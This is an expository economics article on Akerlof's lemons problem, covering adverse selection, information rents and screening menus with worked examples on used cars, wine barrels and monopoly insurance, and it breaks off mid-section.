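# Akerlof's lemons problem and the buyer who offers a menu of prices

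## Akerlof's lemons market and the large buyer

The lemons problem is the tendency of a market to lose its better goods when sellers know the quality of what they sell and buyers do not. "Lemon" is American slang for a defective car, and the economist George Akerlof made used cars the standard example in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). He chose cars because they are easy to picture, then applied the same reasoning to medical insurance for the elderly, hiring, and village moneylenders in India. Economists call the mechanism adverse selection, a term borrowed from insurance. An offer tends to attract mainly the sellers the buyer least wants, because those sellers know something she does not.

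In Akerlof's informal version, someone who buys a new car does not know whether it is a lemon, but has a fair idea after driving it for a year. A stranger cannot tell, so good and bad used cars sell at one price, which reflects the mix. The owner of a good car would get less than it is worth, so he keeps it. As such owners stay out of the market, the mix gets worse and buyers will pay even less. Akerlof compared this to Gresham's law, the rule that bad money drives out good, but noted that the comparison is flawed because both parties to a payment can presumably tell good coins from bad, whereas only the seller can tell a good car from a lemon.

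### Why no price works

Akerlof's formal example has one group of people who own cars and another group who want them. Quality, x, is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values his car at x, in units of money, and a buyer values it at 1.5x, so every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. For a car of quality 1.6, any price between 1.6 and 2.4 would leave both sides better off. If everyone could see quality and the buyers had enough money, every car would change hands.

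Now suppose buyers cannot see quality, so that all cars sell at a single price p, somewhere between 0 and 2. An owner sells only if his car is worth no more to him than p. The cars on offer are then those with quality between 0 and p, and because quality is evenly spread, their average quality is the midpoint, p/2. To a buyer the average car on offer is worth

3/2 × p/2 = 3p/4.

At any price p up to 2, the buyer pays p for a car worth, on average, three quarters of p to her. A higher price brings in better cars, but never enough of them to justify the increase. Above 2 she loses even more, since every car is already for sale and the average one is worth 1.5 to her.

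Cutting the price fails for the same reason. At a price of 2, the average car is worth 1.5 to a buyer, so she offers 1.5. The owners of the best quarter of the cars then withdraw them, average quality falls to 0.75, and the average remaining car is worth 1.125 to her. Each cut lowers the price to three quarters of its previous level. After ten cuts, the price is about 0.11 and all but the worst 6 percent of cars have left the market. The price stops falling only at zero, where nobody trades.

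The market collapses because owners know more about their cars than buyers do. If owners knew as little as buyers, each would value his car at the average quality of 1, buyers would value it at 1.5, and all the cars could sell at a price in between. Akerlof put the loss at half a unit of value per car, the average gain that buyers and owners would have shared.

The total collapse depends on two features of the numbers, the buyer's multiple and a minimum quality of zero. If the buyer valued each car at k times its quality, the average car on offer would be worth kp/2 to her, which covers the price only when k is at least 2. Gerardi, Hörner and Maestri (2014), in *The Role of Commitment in Bilateral Trade*, also find that full trade is possible once the multiple reaches 2. At 1.99 a single price still produces no trade, although every car is worth nearly twice as much to the buyer as to its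 owner. If the worst car had quality 0.2 instead of zero, a price of 0.6 would attract cars averaging 0.4, worth exactly 0.6 to a buyer, and a market in poor cars would survive. The loss of the good cars is therefore a more robust prediction than the extreme case of an empty market.

### Five towns

A simpler version has only two qualities of car. Five towns each have 10 good used cars and 30 bad ones, 200 cars in all. Owners value good cars at $1,000 and bad cars, which they were perhaps about to scrap, at $0. A single large buyer values a good car at $1,300 and a bad one at $200, for parts. She knows how many good cars each town has but not which ones they are, and she cannot inspect the cars.

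If she offers $1,000 for any car, every owner accepts (the owner of a good car is indifferent at that price, but would prefer to sell for one dollar more). In each town she gets ten cars worth $1,300 and thirty worth $200. The forty cars are worth $19,000 in total, or $475 each, and she has paid $1,000 for each. Any offer below $1,000 brings her only bad cars.

| Price offered for any car | Who sells | Cars bought | Worth to the buyer | Total paid | Buyer's result |
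|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | Owners of bad cars | 150 | $30,000 | $150 | +$29,850 |
| $500 | Owners of bad cars | 150 | $30,000 | $75,000 | −$45,000 |
| $1,000 | All owners | 200 | $95,000 | $200,000 | −$105,000 |

According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), written for the Nobel prize that Akerlof shared with Michael Spence and Joseph Stiglitz, good cars drop out of a market of this kind when their owners value them above what the average car is worth to a buyer. In this example, owners value a good car at $1,000, and the average car is worth $475 to a buyer. An offer of $1,000 would break even only if at least 30 of the 40 cars in a town were good.

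Unlike Akerlof's market, this one does not empty. The bad cars sell, which is efficient because they are worth $200 to the buyer and nothing to their owners. The 50 good cars do not sell, although each is worth $300 more to the buyer than to its owner, so $15,000 of potential gain is lost. A buyer who could see quality would pay $1,000 for each good car and $1 for each bad one, and would gain $44,850 in total.

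### What a large buyer changes

Akerlof's buyers are numerous and small, and none of them sets the price. In *The Nature of Equilibrium in Markets with Adverse Selection*, Wilson (1980) compared what happens in a variant of the used-car market when an auctioneer, the buyers or the sellers set prices. Only the auctioneer necessarily produces a single price that balances supply and demand. When buyers or sellers set prices, several prices may coexist, with more cars on offer than buyers will take at some or all of those prices.

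The outcome also depends on which side makes the offer. A seller who names a price may reveal what he knows, and buyers will interpret the price accordingly. Durvasula and Roughgarden (2026), in *The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons*, give an example in which sellers learn only whether their item's quality lies below some low threshold. Most learn that it does not, yet in one possible outcome buyers take every affordable offer as a sign that the item is below the threshold. Sellers of items above it then cannot get an acceptable price, and only the rare bad items sell. Other outcomes of the same example are far better, so the result depends largely on expectations. An uninformed buyer's offer cannot prompt such inferences, because she has no knowledge of quality to reveal.

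Anyone who makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer is tempted to hold out for better terms and will lose some worthwhile trades by doing so, even when quality is not in doubt. Durvasula and Roughgarden count this loss separately from adverse selection. In the five towns it is zero, because every owner of a bad car accepts $1. Competing buyers would bid that price up towards $200, so market power lets a lone buyer keep money that would otherwise go to the sellers, but it does not by itself get her the good cars.

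Her size might help in other ways. She deals with many sellers at once, so she can compare their claims with what she knows about how many of the cars are good. If all 40 owners in a town say their cars are good, she knows that 30 of them are lying, though not which 30. She can also announce rules in advance that a small buyer couldn't enforce. Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Tejada (2019), in *Lemons and Peaches*, study such a buyer, who wants a given number of good items and has a budget for them. Their benchmark, which they call brute force, is to buy everything in a group at the good-quality price. In one of the five towns, that would cost $40,000 and yield ten good cars. She would pay $4,000 for each good car, though its owner would have sold it for $1,000.

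So can several prices do what one cannot? The buyer would post more than one offer and leave the owners to sort themselves.

### Types, menus and the price of honesty

In economics, a seller's type is what he privately knows about himself or his good. The five towns have two types of seller, owners of good cars and owners of bad ones. A seller's reservation price is the lowest payment he will accept, which is $1,000 for a good car and $0 for a bad one. Adverse selection comes from the link between type and reservation price. As *Persuasion in Lemons Markets* (2025) puts it in restating Akerlof's market, sellers of lower types have lower reservation prices and are therefore more eager to trade.

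A menu is a published list of offers from which each seller picks one, and screening means designing the menu so that different types of seller pick different offers. The obvious menu for the five towns, $1,000 for a good car and $100 for a bad one, fails because there is no inspection. An owner of a bad car can say it is good and collect $1,000, and he loses nothing by lying. All 200 owners therefore choose the $1,000 offer, which puts the buyer back in the bottom row of the table.

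The menu breaks the truth-telling constraint, or incentive compatibility, which requires that no type of seller gain by picking the offer meant for another. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) credits this notion to Leonid Hurwicz. A second requirement, the participation constraint, is that no seller end up worse off by taking part. Write G for the payment to someone who says his car is good and B for the payment to someone who says it is bad. Owners of good cars take part only if G is at least $1,000, and owners of bad cars tell the truth only if B is at least G. To satisfy both constraints, the buyer must pay at least $1,000 for a bad car whose owner would have given it up for nothing.

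That $1,000 is an information rent, the amount a buyer must pay a seller above his reservation price to keep him from posing as another type. It explains the figures in the table. To buy 50 good cars and gain $15,000 on them, she has to pay $150,000 in rents on 150 bad cars. A menu can help her only if it reduces these rents, which a menu of two prices with no other terms cannot do.

Menus do work in some other markets, such as insurance. Insurers cannot see how risky a customer is, but they can offer full cover at a high premium alongside a cheaper policy with a deductible, the part of a loss that the customer bears himself. In the model that Stiglitz built with Michael Rothschild, high-risk customers pay the higher premium to avoid the deductible, and low-risk customers take the cheaper policy. They choose differently because a deductible is worse for someone who expects to make a claim.

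Whether a menu that looks good on paper would work depends partly on commitment, the buyer's ability to bind herself to announced rules even when she would later prefer to break them. Suppose a menu did persuade all 200 owners to tell the truth. The buyer would then know exactly which cars were bad and would want to withhold whatever she had promised for them. Owners who expect this will not tell the truth. Gerardi and colleagues distinguish full commitment, under which the buyer must go through with a purchase even if she learns from the resulting terms that she will lose by it, from a weaker arrangement in which she may still refuse. Some schemes are possible only with full commitment.

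An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no participant can gain by changing only their own choice. The $1 offer in the five towns leads to an equilibrium in which owners of bad cars accept and owners of good cars refuse, because an owner of a good car would lose $999 by accepting and an owner of a bad car would lose $1 by refusing. A scheme can have more than one equilibrium, and the truth-telling constraint guarantees only that honesty is one of them. Sellers might settle on another in which many of them lie, and a buyer who had counted on honesty could then face a very large bill.

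Economists have given three answers to whether a menu of prices can help the buyer. The first is that a single price is the best he can do. Riley and Zeckhauser reached a similar conclusion in *Optimal Selling Strategies* for the reverse case, where a seller who can commit to his prices meets risk-neutral buyers one at a time. The second is that a menu works if each price comes with another term, such as a smaller quantity, a delay or a chance of no sale, that matters more to owners of one kind of car than the other. The third and most ambitious is that the buyer can extract nearly all the surplus by making each payment depend on what all the sellers claim. Crémer and McLean studied the classical scheme of this kind in 1988, for auctions. The "Devil's Menu" of Gersbach and colleagues is a more recent variant for lemons markets, and *Sophisticated Attacks on Decoy Ballots* (2017) had already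 sketched it for a buyer who knows how many used cars are good but not which ones.

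## The case that one price is the best a buyer can do

If the menu listed only prices, every owner in the five towns would ask for the highest, and the buyer could not use the menu to tell them apart. The stronger claim for a single price is that it does at least as well as any menu even when the buyer attaches a condition to each offer. The natural condition is a probability of purchase. An owner who asks for a high price then risks keeping his car, and he loses more by keeping it if it is worthless to him.

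### A coin toss for $1,000

Suppose the buyer gives every owner a choice. He can sell for certain at $500, or he can ask for $1,000 and have a coin toss determine whether she buys. The owner of a good car won't sell for $500, so he takes the coin toss. The owner of a bad car gets $500 on average either way, so adding a dollar to the sure offer would make him prefer it. The buyer can therefore tell good cars from bad ones without inspecting them.

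The trouble is the cost. Let x be the probability that she buys from an owner who asks for $1,000. The owner of a bad car can collect $1,000x on average by posing as the owner of a good one, so the sure price has to be $1,000x too. If a share s of the cars are good, her average profit per car is

s × 300x + (1 − s) × (200 − 1,000x) = 200(1 − s) + (1,300s − 1,000)x.

This is a straight line in x, with slope 1,300s − 1,000. In the five towns a quarter of the cars are good, so the slope is −675. Each extra ten percentage points of probability costs her $13,500 over the 200 cars.

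| Chance x of buying at $1,000 | Sure price | Good cars bought, on average | Bad cars bought | Buyer's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 0 | 150 | +$30,000 |
| 0.2 | $200 | 10 | 150 | +$3,000 |
| 0.5 | $500 | 25 | 150 | −$37,500 |
| 1 | $1,000 | 50 | 150 | −$105,000 |

A straight line is highest at one of its ends. When the slope is negative, the best x is 0, and she buys only bad cars at a price near zero. When the slope is positive, the best x is 1, and everyone sells at $1,000. Each end is a single price, and no x in between does better than the higher end.

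She buys good cars only if s exceeds 1,000/1,300, or about 77 percent, which is higher than the share she needs to break even. In a town with 30 good cars and 10 bad ones, she would make $1,000 by offering $1,000 per car, but $2,000 by offering almost nothing and buying only the bad cars. So the 30 good cars would stay with their owners, even though she could have bought them at a profit.

The menu also doesn't make good cars cheaper. At x = 0.2, the buyer pays $40,000 in total and gets ten good cars on average, the same as if she had bought every car in one town.

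### The general argument

The result also holds with more than two qualities. In the proof, x is still a probability of purchase, although Akerlof used x for quality.

- c is what a car is worth to its owner, and so his reservation price.
- v(c) is what the same car is worth to the buyer.
- F(c) is the share of owners whose value is c or lower.
- f(c) is the density of owners at c, meaning the share of owners per unit of value around that point.
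- x(c) is the probability that she buys from an owner with value c, and t(c) is what she pays him on average, counting the times she pays nothing.

An owner who picks his own offer gains t(c) − c·x(c). Take two owners with values c and d, where d is the higher. Neither gains by picking the other's offer if

t(c) − c·x(c) ≥ t(d) − c·x(d), and

t(d) − d·x(d) ≥ t(c) − d·x(c).

Adding the two lines cancels the payments and leaves (d − c)(x(c) − x(d)) ≥ 0. Since d is larger than c, x(d) cannot be larger than x(c), so the probability of a sale cannot rise as the owner's value goes up. Muthoo and Mutuswami (2007), in *Imperfect Competition and Efficiency in Lemons Markets*, derive the two-quality version, in which good items can sell no more often than lemons. This rules out the menu the buyer would most like, under which only the owners of good cars would sell.

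An owner whose value is below c by a small amount e can always take the offer meant for the owner at c. He would gain e·x(c) more from it than that owner does, because with probability x(c) he hands over a car worth e less to him. The buyer therefore has to leave him at least that much more rent. The owner with the highest value needs no rent, so adding up these differences from the top down gives each owner a rent equal to the sum of x over all the values above his own.

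So buying a little more often from owners at c has two effects. It brings in v(c) − c for each of them, and there are f(c) of them. It also raises the rent of everyone with a lower value, and there are F(c) of those. Per owner at c, the extra rent is F(c)/f(c), and the buyer's expected profit is the average over all owners of

x(c) × [v(c) − c − F(c)/f(c)].

Zhang (2025), in *Optimal Procurement Design*, gives this formula for a buyer who faces several possible suppliers. He calls the bracketed term the buyer's virtual surplus, which is the gain from a trade minus the rent the trade obliges her to pay other people. The slope in the five towns has the same two parts, since 1,300s − 1,000 equals 300s − 1,000(1 − s), a gain of $300 on each good car minus a rent of $1,000 on each bad one.

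The buyer still has to choose x(c), which must lie between 0 and 1 and never increase with c. The best choice is a single step, with x equal to 1 up to some value of c and 0 beyond it. This is the same as posting one price, because every owner whose value is below the price sells and every other owner refuses.

To see why one price is best, take a menu with two offers, a certain sale at 0.8 or a 60 percent chance of a sale at 1. Owners with values up to 0.5 prefer the certain sale, and those between 0.5 and 1 prefer the gamble. Suppose the buyer instead posts a single price chosen by lottery, 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 with probability 0.4. Owners with values up to 0.5 sell at either price and receive 0.8 on average. Owners between 0.5 and 1 sell only when the price is 1. Every owner sells as often as under the menu and gets the same average payment, so the buyer's profit is the same.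 But the lottery's profit is an average of the profits from the two prices, and an average cannot exceed the larger of the two, so the buyer would do at least as well by always posting the more profitable price.

Any menu that satisfies the truth-telling constraint is equivalent to some lottery of this kind, with more prices if the menu has more offers. The coin toss in the five towns is an even lottery between $0 and $1,000, and its result of −$37,500 is halfway between +$30,000 and −$105,000.

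Riley and Zeckhauser proved the corresponding result for a seller facing privately informed buyers, using a different proof. They divided the range of values into stretches where their version of the bracket is either positive or negative. The seller wants the probability of a sale to be as high as possible on the positive stretches and as low as possible on the negative ones, but the probability can move in only one direction. They showed that he can improve on any intermediate level by either eliminating it or raising it to the next one, until only one jump remains. The proof holds however many times the bracket changes sign, which matters for lemons because v(c) can have almost any shape.

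They explain the result with haggling. A seller who might lower his price can charge eager customers more than reluctant ones, but he also gives eager customers a reason to refuse his first price. The second effect is always at least as large as the first. In the five towns, an owner of a bad car will not accept $1 now if he knows he may be offered $1,000 later.

### Akerlof's market again

In Akerlof's example owners' values run evenly from 0 to 2. The share of owners at or below c is then c/2, the density is 1/2, and F(c)/f(c) is simply c. A car is worth 1.5c to the buyer. The bracket becomes

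1.5c − c − c = −c/2,

which is negative for every car except the very worst. Whatever menu she writes, each purchase lowers her expected profit, and the best she can do is buy nothing.

Akerlof looked only at single prices, so his argument left open whether another arrangement might revive the market. Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, answer this question with a theorem that they credit to Samuelson (1984), in *Bargaining under asymmetric information*, and Myerson (1985), in *Analysis of two bargaining problems with incomplete information*. The theorem covers any arrangement between one informed seller and one uninformed buyer. An arrangement that both would enter freely, and in which the seller tells the truth, exists if and only if x(c) never rises and the average of x(c) times the bracket is at least zero. With a bracket of −c/2, the average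 can reach zero only if x is zero throughout. So even a mediator with no interest in the buyer's profit could not get any car sold unless an outsider covered the losses. The result extends to delayed purchases if both sides discount the future at the same rate.

For every car to sell at a single price, the average car must be worth at least as much to the buyer as the best car is to its owner. The theorem also extends this condition to every menu. Neither Akerlof's market nor the five towns meets it.

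In a milder case, the worst car has quality 0.2 instead of zero. The rent term F(c)/f(c) is then c − 0.2, and the bracket is 0.2 − c/2, which is positive below c = 0.4 and negative above it. So the buyer's best menu is a single price of 0.4, well below the break-even price of 0.6. The cars she gets have an average quality of 0.3 and are worth 0.45 to her on average.

### Several suppliers and one purchase

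So far the buyer could buy every car it could profit from. But a government department that needs one software system can choose only one of the firms offering to supply it. The usual method is an auction, which gives the contract to the lowest bidder. If better work costs more to supply, the lowest bidder is likely to be the worst supplier.

In *Optimal Procurement Mechanisms*, Manelli and Vincent (1995) found that auctions are often inefficient for this problem. In many cases the best method is to make each supplier a take-it-or-leave-it offer in turn. They worked out exactly when each method is best. In an earlier version (1992), they described the cases that favour the auction as a small class.

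A buyer can earn more by offering one supplier a fixed price than by running an auction. Suppose two suppliers each have one item, whose value to its owner, c, is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and whose value to the buyer is 3c. In the auction, the lower bid wins and the buyer pays the winner the other supplier's bid, so it makes sense for each to bid his true value. The winner's c then averages 1/3 and the payment averages 2/3, so the buyer gets an item worth 1 to her on average and keeps 1/3. If she instead picks one supplier at random and offers him a price of 1, he accepts, the item is worth 1.5 to her on average, and she keeps 1/2.

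Now suppose the item is worth 2 to her whoever supplies it. The auction leaves her with 4/3, and the fixed offer leaves her with 1. She wants the lowest bidder here because the bracket, 2 − c − c = 2 − 2c, falls as the supplier's value rises. In the first case the bracket was 3c − c − c = c, which rises with the supplier's value, so she did not want the lowest bidder.

The bracket may also rise over some ranges and fall over others. Zhang shows that, under mild conditions, the buyer should then run an auction that allows bids only within certain intervals. A supplier who wants to bid in a gap has to move up to the next permitted bid, where he ties with others who have done the same, and a random draw picks the winner. Suppliers therefore compete on price only where quality is a minor worry. Lopomo, Persico and Villa (2023) had already covered a simpler case, in which a minimum bid is enough.

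Riley and Zeckhauser found a related exception to their rule. A seller has one object and two potential buyers, each of whom values it at 1/2, 3/4 or 1, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. If the seller cannot return to a buyer who has refused, he should ask the first for 3/4 and the second for 1/2, which brings him about 0.69 on average. If he can return, he should ask the first for 7/8, then the second for 3/4, and then offer the object to the first again at 1/2. That raises his average to about 0.73, because the first buyer risks losing the object to the second by refusing. The best auction would bring the same amount. The advantage of returning shrinks as the number of buyers grows, and it disappears when the supply of buyers is unlimited, unless the seller is still learning what buyers are willing to pay.

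When several sellers compete for one sale, a uniform take-it-or-leave-it price is best only for some combinations of cost and value. More sellers do not necessarily help. Muthoo and Mutuswami consider a buyer who wants one item in a market where lemons are common and good items offer the larger gain from trade. Beyond a certain number of sellers, each new one lowers the share of the possible gains that the best arrangement can achieve.

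### What the result assumes

The single-price theorem assumes that each seller has one indivisible good and that the buyer cares only about her expected profit. It also assumes that payoffs are linear, so a half chance of $1,000 is exactly as good as $500. If payoffs are not linear, the equivalence between menus and lotteries no longer holds. For example, *When to Haggle* (Miller, Piankov and Zeckhauser, 2001) finds that a seller facing risk-averse buyers can gain by sometimes making a second offer after the first is rejected.

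The theorem also assumes that types are independent, meaning that what one owner knows about his car reveals nothing about anyone else's. This lets the buyer treat each owner separately. The assumption is false in the five towns, where she knows that each town has exactly ten good cars, so the theorem doesn't cover a scheme that uses those totals.

The buyer also needs full commitment. Under the coin-toss menu, the owners who ask for $1,000 are exactly those with good cars, and she would make $300 on each, but she still has to turn half of them away. A single low price requires the same commitment. Once the owners of bad cars have accepted $1, she knows that everyone left has a good car and would like to offer them $1,000. If the owners of bad cars expect that offer, they will refuse the $1 too. Riley and Zeckhauser say in a footnote that a vendor who can get away with it would ideally announce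 fixed prices and bend them when a sale would otherwise be lost.

Even under all these assumptions, a menu with two steps can be best if the aim changes. Muthoo and Mutuswami look for the arrangement that creates the largest total gain for buyers and sellers together without the buyer losing money. In the five towns, this means choosing the highest x at which she still breaks even. Her result falls from +$30,000 at x = 0 to −$105,000 at x = 1, and reaches zero at x = 2/9. There she buys about 11 good cars, and the total gain is about $3,300 larger than with bad cars alone. The entire total gain goes to the owners of bad cars, who receive $222 each. Neither single price does as well, since $0 brings in no good cars and $1,000 loses her $105,000. Zhang finds the same effect in procurement, where a buyer who gives weight to the total gain but must break even may need to draw her maximum price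 at random.

A public body might well have such an aim, but for a profit-seeking buyer the two-step menu is never better than the best single price.

### Changing what people know

Better information might help the buyer even if better offers cannot. Kartik and Zhong (2026), in *Lemonade from lemons*, keep the single posted price and vary what each side knows. They reverse Akerlof's roles. The seller names the price, and in their lemons case the buyer is the informed side, much as an insurance customer may know his own health better than the insurer does. Only the labels differ, so their uninformed seller corresponds to the buyer in the five towns, and their informed buyer to the car owners.

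They assume that every trade is worth making, and ask how the two sides can end up dividing the gain. When the informed side knows everything, any division is possible as long as the side naming the price gets at least what it would earn if it knew nothing. Giving the side that names the price partial information makes these divisions possible by splitting the market into groups.

In the five towns example, suppose a mechanic gives the buyer a list of 65 promising cars, containing all 50 good ones and 15 of the bad. Good cars make up 50/65 of the list, or about 77 percent, which is exactly the share at which she is indifferent between offering $1,000 and offering almost nothing. If she offers $1,000 for each car on the list and almost nothing for each of the other 135, every car in the five towns sells. She makes $3,000 on the list and $27,000 on the rest, the same $30,000 as before. The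 additional $15,000 of gain goes to the 15 owners whose bad cars got onto the list. With a more accurate mechanic she would keep some of that gain, and with a perfect one she would keep all of it and make $45,000.

The buyer can also gain if the owners have less information. If none of them could tell a good car from a bad one, each would value his car at the average of $250. She could then buy all 200 at that price and again make $45,000. Kartik and Zhong show that an uninformed price-setter can always profit from making the other side's information less precise, unless she already captures the whole gain from trade.

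Their most striking result concerns markets that have collapsed completely, as Akerlof's does. In such a market, giving the price-setter partial information can produce every possible division of the gains from trade, even though the other side remains fully informed. With the right partial information, every car can be sold, whereas without it no menu could sell even one. The single-price theorem still holds, because whatever the price-setter knows, as long as the other side knows more, a posted price earns her as much as any more elaborate scheme.

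Information is free in their model, and nobody has to decide whether to acquire it. That decision would matter in the five towns, where the buyer would pay up to $15,000 for a perfect inspection of all 200 cars but nothing for the list of 65, since the list would not change her profit.

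## The case for tying each price to a quantity, a delay or a chance of sale

A single price is best when each equal increase in the chance of buying a good car changes the buyer's profit by the same amount. But with goods that come in amounts, such as grain or hours of work, the first part of a purchase is often worth more to the buyer than the last. She may then do best to buy only part of each good item, and a menu lets her do that while still buying the whole of each bad one.

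Such a menu pairs a high price per unit with a restriction, for instance a limit on the amount. The restriction hurts the owner of a bad item more, because whatever he doesn't sell is worthless, while the owner of a good item keeps something he values. The owner of the bad item would therefore rather accept a lower price per unit and sell everything. Economists call this the single-crossing property. If each curve on a graph of payment against quantity joins the offers that a seller likes equally well, a curve for one type of seller crosses a curve for the other at most once.

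### Half a barrel of wine

A merchant buys from many small vineyards, each with one barrel of young wine. The quality will not show for years, but each winemaker already knows it. Three quarters of the barrels are good. A good barrel is worth $1,000 to its owner, and a fraction of it is worth the same fraction of $1,000. A bad barrel is worth nothing to its owner and $200 to the merchant, who can turn it into vinegar. She wants to stock wines from many vineyards, so she values the first bottles from each the most. A share x of a good barrel is worth 2,600x − 1,300x² dollars to her, which comes to $975 for half a barrel and $1,300 for a whole one. She has no rivals and can commit to whatever she announces.

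If she could recognise good wine, she would buy it until extra wine was worth no more to her than to the winemaker. When she buys a share x, extra wine is worth 2,600 − 2,600x dollars per barrel to her. This falls to the winemaker's value of 1,000 dollars when x is 1,600/2,600, or about 0.62. She would also buy all the bad wine.

She cannot recognise it, so she has to offer at least 1,000x for a share x of a good barrel. The owner of a bad barrel can take the same offer and hand over some of his worthless wine. To get his whole barrel she must therefore pay him 1,000x as well. Her average profit per barrel is

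3/4 × (2,600x − 1,300x² − 1,000x) + 1/4 × (200 − 1,000x) = 50 + 950x − 975x².

This is highest when x is 950/1,950, or about 0.487. Her menu offers $487 for 0.487 of a barrel, or a few cents more for a whole one. The first offer works out at $1,000 a barrel and the second at less than half that. The owner of a bad barrel still takes the second because any wine he kept would be worthless to him, so the whole $487 he receives is rent.

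*The Rent Extraction-Efficiency Trade-Off*, a textbook chapter on contracts of this kind, reaches the same figure by adding an information cost to the ordinary cost of the good. When the merchant buys a little more from every owner of a good barrel, she must also pay more to every owner of a bad one. Since there is one bad barrel for every three good ones, an extra barrel's worth of good wine costs her $1,000 for the wine plus a third of $1,000 in rents, or $1,333. Her value for extra wine falls to $1,333 at x = 0.487.

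| Share of each good barrel bought | Paid to each winemaker | Gain from trade per barrel | Rent per barrel | Merchant's profit per barrel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $50 | $0 | $50 |
| 0.3 | $300 | $322 | $75 | $247 |
| 0.487 | $487 | $403 | $122 | $281 |
| 0.615 | $615 | $419 | $154 | $265 |
| 1 | $1,000 | $275 | $250 | $25 |

The last three columns are averages over good and bad barrels. The top and bottom rows each show a single price for a whole barrel, and the better of the two earns the buyer $50.

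She buys some good wine only because her valuation is not linear. If every part of a good barrel were equally valuable to her and the whole were still worth $1,300, her profit would be 50 − 25x and she would buy none. Lester, Shourideh and colleagues (2016), in *Screening and Adverse Selection in Frictional Markets*, find that a lone buyer with linear values gains nothing from offering a menu of quantities.

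The best x also depends on the share of good barrels, s, and equals 1 − 1,000/(2,600s). If half the barrels are good, she buys only 0.23 of each good one, and if 38 percent or fewer are good, she buys none of the good ones. That threshold is still much lower than the 77 percent she would need with linear values. According to the textbook chapter, a buyer always buys some of the good items if the first drop is worth enormously more to her than the next, though she may buy none if each deal has a fixed cost.

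The merchant needs only one offer for each type. The revelation principle implies that she could not achieve anything more by adding offers or by exchanging messages with a winemaker first.

Her menu depends on bad wine being worth something to her. Owners will tell the truth only if those with bad barrels sell at least as much as those with good ones. Suppose bad wine made no vinegar and she had to pay someone to take it away. She would want to pay its owners to keep it, but owners of good barrels would claim that money too. The best she could do is make everyone the same offer. The textbook chapter uses Guesnerie and Laffont's term for this, non-responsiveness. It arises when the buyer wants more from the sellers who are less willing to sell.

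### The monopoly insurer

*Monopoly, Non-linear Pricing and Imperfect Information* (Stiglitz, 1977) works out such a menu for an insurer with no competitors. The insurer knows what share of its customers are high-risk and what share are low-risk, but cannot tell which customers are which. A high-risk customer corresponds to the owner of a bad barrel, since he is the most eager to deal and the insurer wants him least.

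Suppose each customer has $100,000 and would lose $64,000 in an accident. The probability of an accident is 1/2 for high-risk customers and 1/4 for low-risk customers, so their average losses are $32,000 and $16,000. Suppose customers judge their prospects by the average square root of their wealth, a common way to represent a dislike of risk. High-risk customers would then pay up to $36,000 for full cover, and low-risk customers up to $19,000.

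The insurer cannot offer full cover at both $19,000 and $36,000, because everyone would choose the lower price. If 85 percent of potential customers are low risks, selling to everyone at $19,000 earns an average of $600 per customer. Selling only to high risks at $36,000 also earns $600 when averaged over all potential customers. The best menu offers full cover for $27,750 or $30,000 of cover for $9,750, and earns an average of $1,275. High risks are just willing to take full cover rather than the smaller policy, and low risks are just willing to take the smaller policy rather than none.

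Dionne, Fombaron and Doherty (2012), in *Adverse Selection in Insurance Contracting*, give Stiglitz's general results for two risk types. High risks get full cover for less than they would be willing to pay, while low risks get partial cover and are no better off than without insurance. Low risks get no cover if there are too many high risks, and in the example the limit is three high risks for every eight low ones.

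As low-risk customers become more common, the insurer sells them more cover and charges high-risk customers less for full cover. Szalay proves this in *Monopoly, Non-linear Pricing, and Imperfect Information* (2008) and explains that the insurer then cares less about extracting money from the high-risk customers. Under her formula, the merchant likewise buys more of each good barrel, and pays larger rents, when good barrels are more common.

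The pattern also holds with more than two types. Chade and Schlee (2012), in *Optimal insurance with adverse selection*, prove for any distribution of risks that the highest risks get the efficient amount of cover and the others get less. They also extend the results beyond insurance. Andraos and Ghossoub (2026), in *Incentive Pareto Efficiency in Monopoly Insurance Markets with Adverse Selection*, let customers differ in both their likely losses and their dislike of risk. In their main case, riskier customers also dislike risk more, and a menu that maximises a weighted total of everyone's welfare gives the riskier customers more cover at higher premiums.

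### Making the cheap version worse

The monopolist in Mussa and Rosen's *Monopoly and Product Quality* (1978) is a seller that offers a range of products to customers who differ in how much they care about quality, which only they know. The customers who care more about quality are the ones who can collect a rent, because they can always buy the cheaper product instead.

Suppose a unit of quality is worth $10 to ordinary customers and $12 to keen ones, there are equal numbers of each, and a product of quality q costs q²/2 dollars to make. The efficient quality is then 10 for ordinary customers and 12 for keen ones. If the firm sells quality 10 for $100, a keen customer who buys it gains $20, because it is worth $120 to him. The firm can therefore charge him at most $124 for quality 12, which is worth $144 to him.

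The firm can earn more by making the cheaper product slightly worse. Cutting its quality from 10 to 9 loses the firm $0.50 on each ordinary customer but lets it charge each keen customer $2 more for the better product. Cutting from 9 to 8 loses $1.50 and again gains $2. Cutting from 8 to 7 would lose $2.50 for the same $2 gain, so the firm stops at 8. It sells the quality-8 product for $80 and the quality-12 product for $128.

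Mussa and Rosen show that a firm always profits from lowering the quality it sells to ordinary customers at least slightly below the efficient level. At that level, the last bit of quality costs the firm about as much as the ordinary customer will pay for it, so the firm loses almost nothing by removing it, while the price it can charge keen customers rises at a steady rate. The merchant chooses 0.487 over 0.615 for the same reason. She gives up $16 of trade per barrel and saves $32 in rents.

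With many types of customer, Mussa and Rosen's monopolist lowers quality for almost everyone below the keenest. It often prices the least keen out of the market, yet sells a wider range of qualities than competing firms would. It sometimes sells several neighbouring types the same product, because separating them would mean selling a keener customer a worse product than a less keen one.

Mussa and Rosen's model only partly matches the lemons problem, because their firm has the same costs whoever buys. Its menu serves only to extract more money from customers. But the merchant makes $471 on each good barrel and loses $287 on each bad one. Lester and colleagues point out that when types differ in this way, screening also reduces the damage from adverse selection.

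### A chance of no sale, or a wait

A limit on quantity doesn't work for a single house, but a chance of no sale can replace it. Mallick (2023), in *How Markets Disrupt Mediated Trade*, gives the example of an estate agent who lets owners choose between a low price with an almost certain sale and a high price at which the house may not sell. An owner who knows that his house has hidden faults is more eager to sell it.

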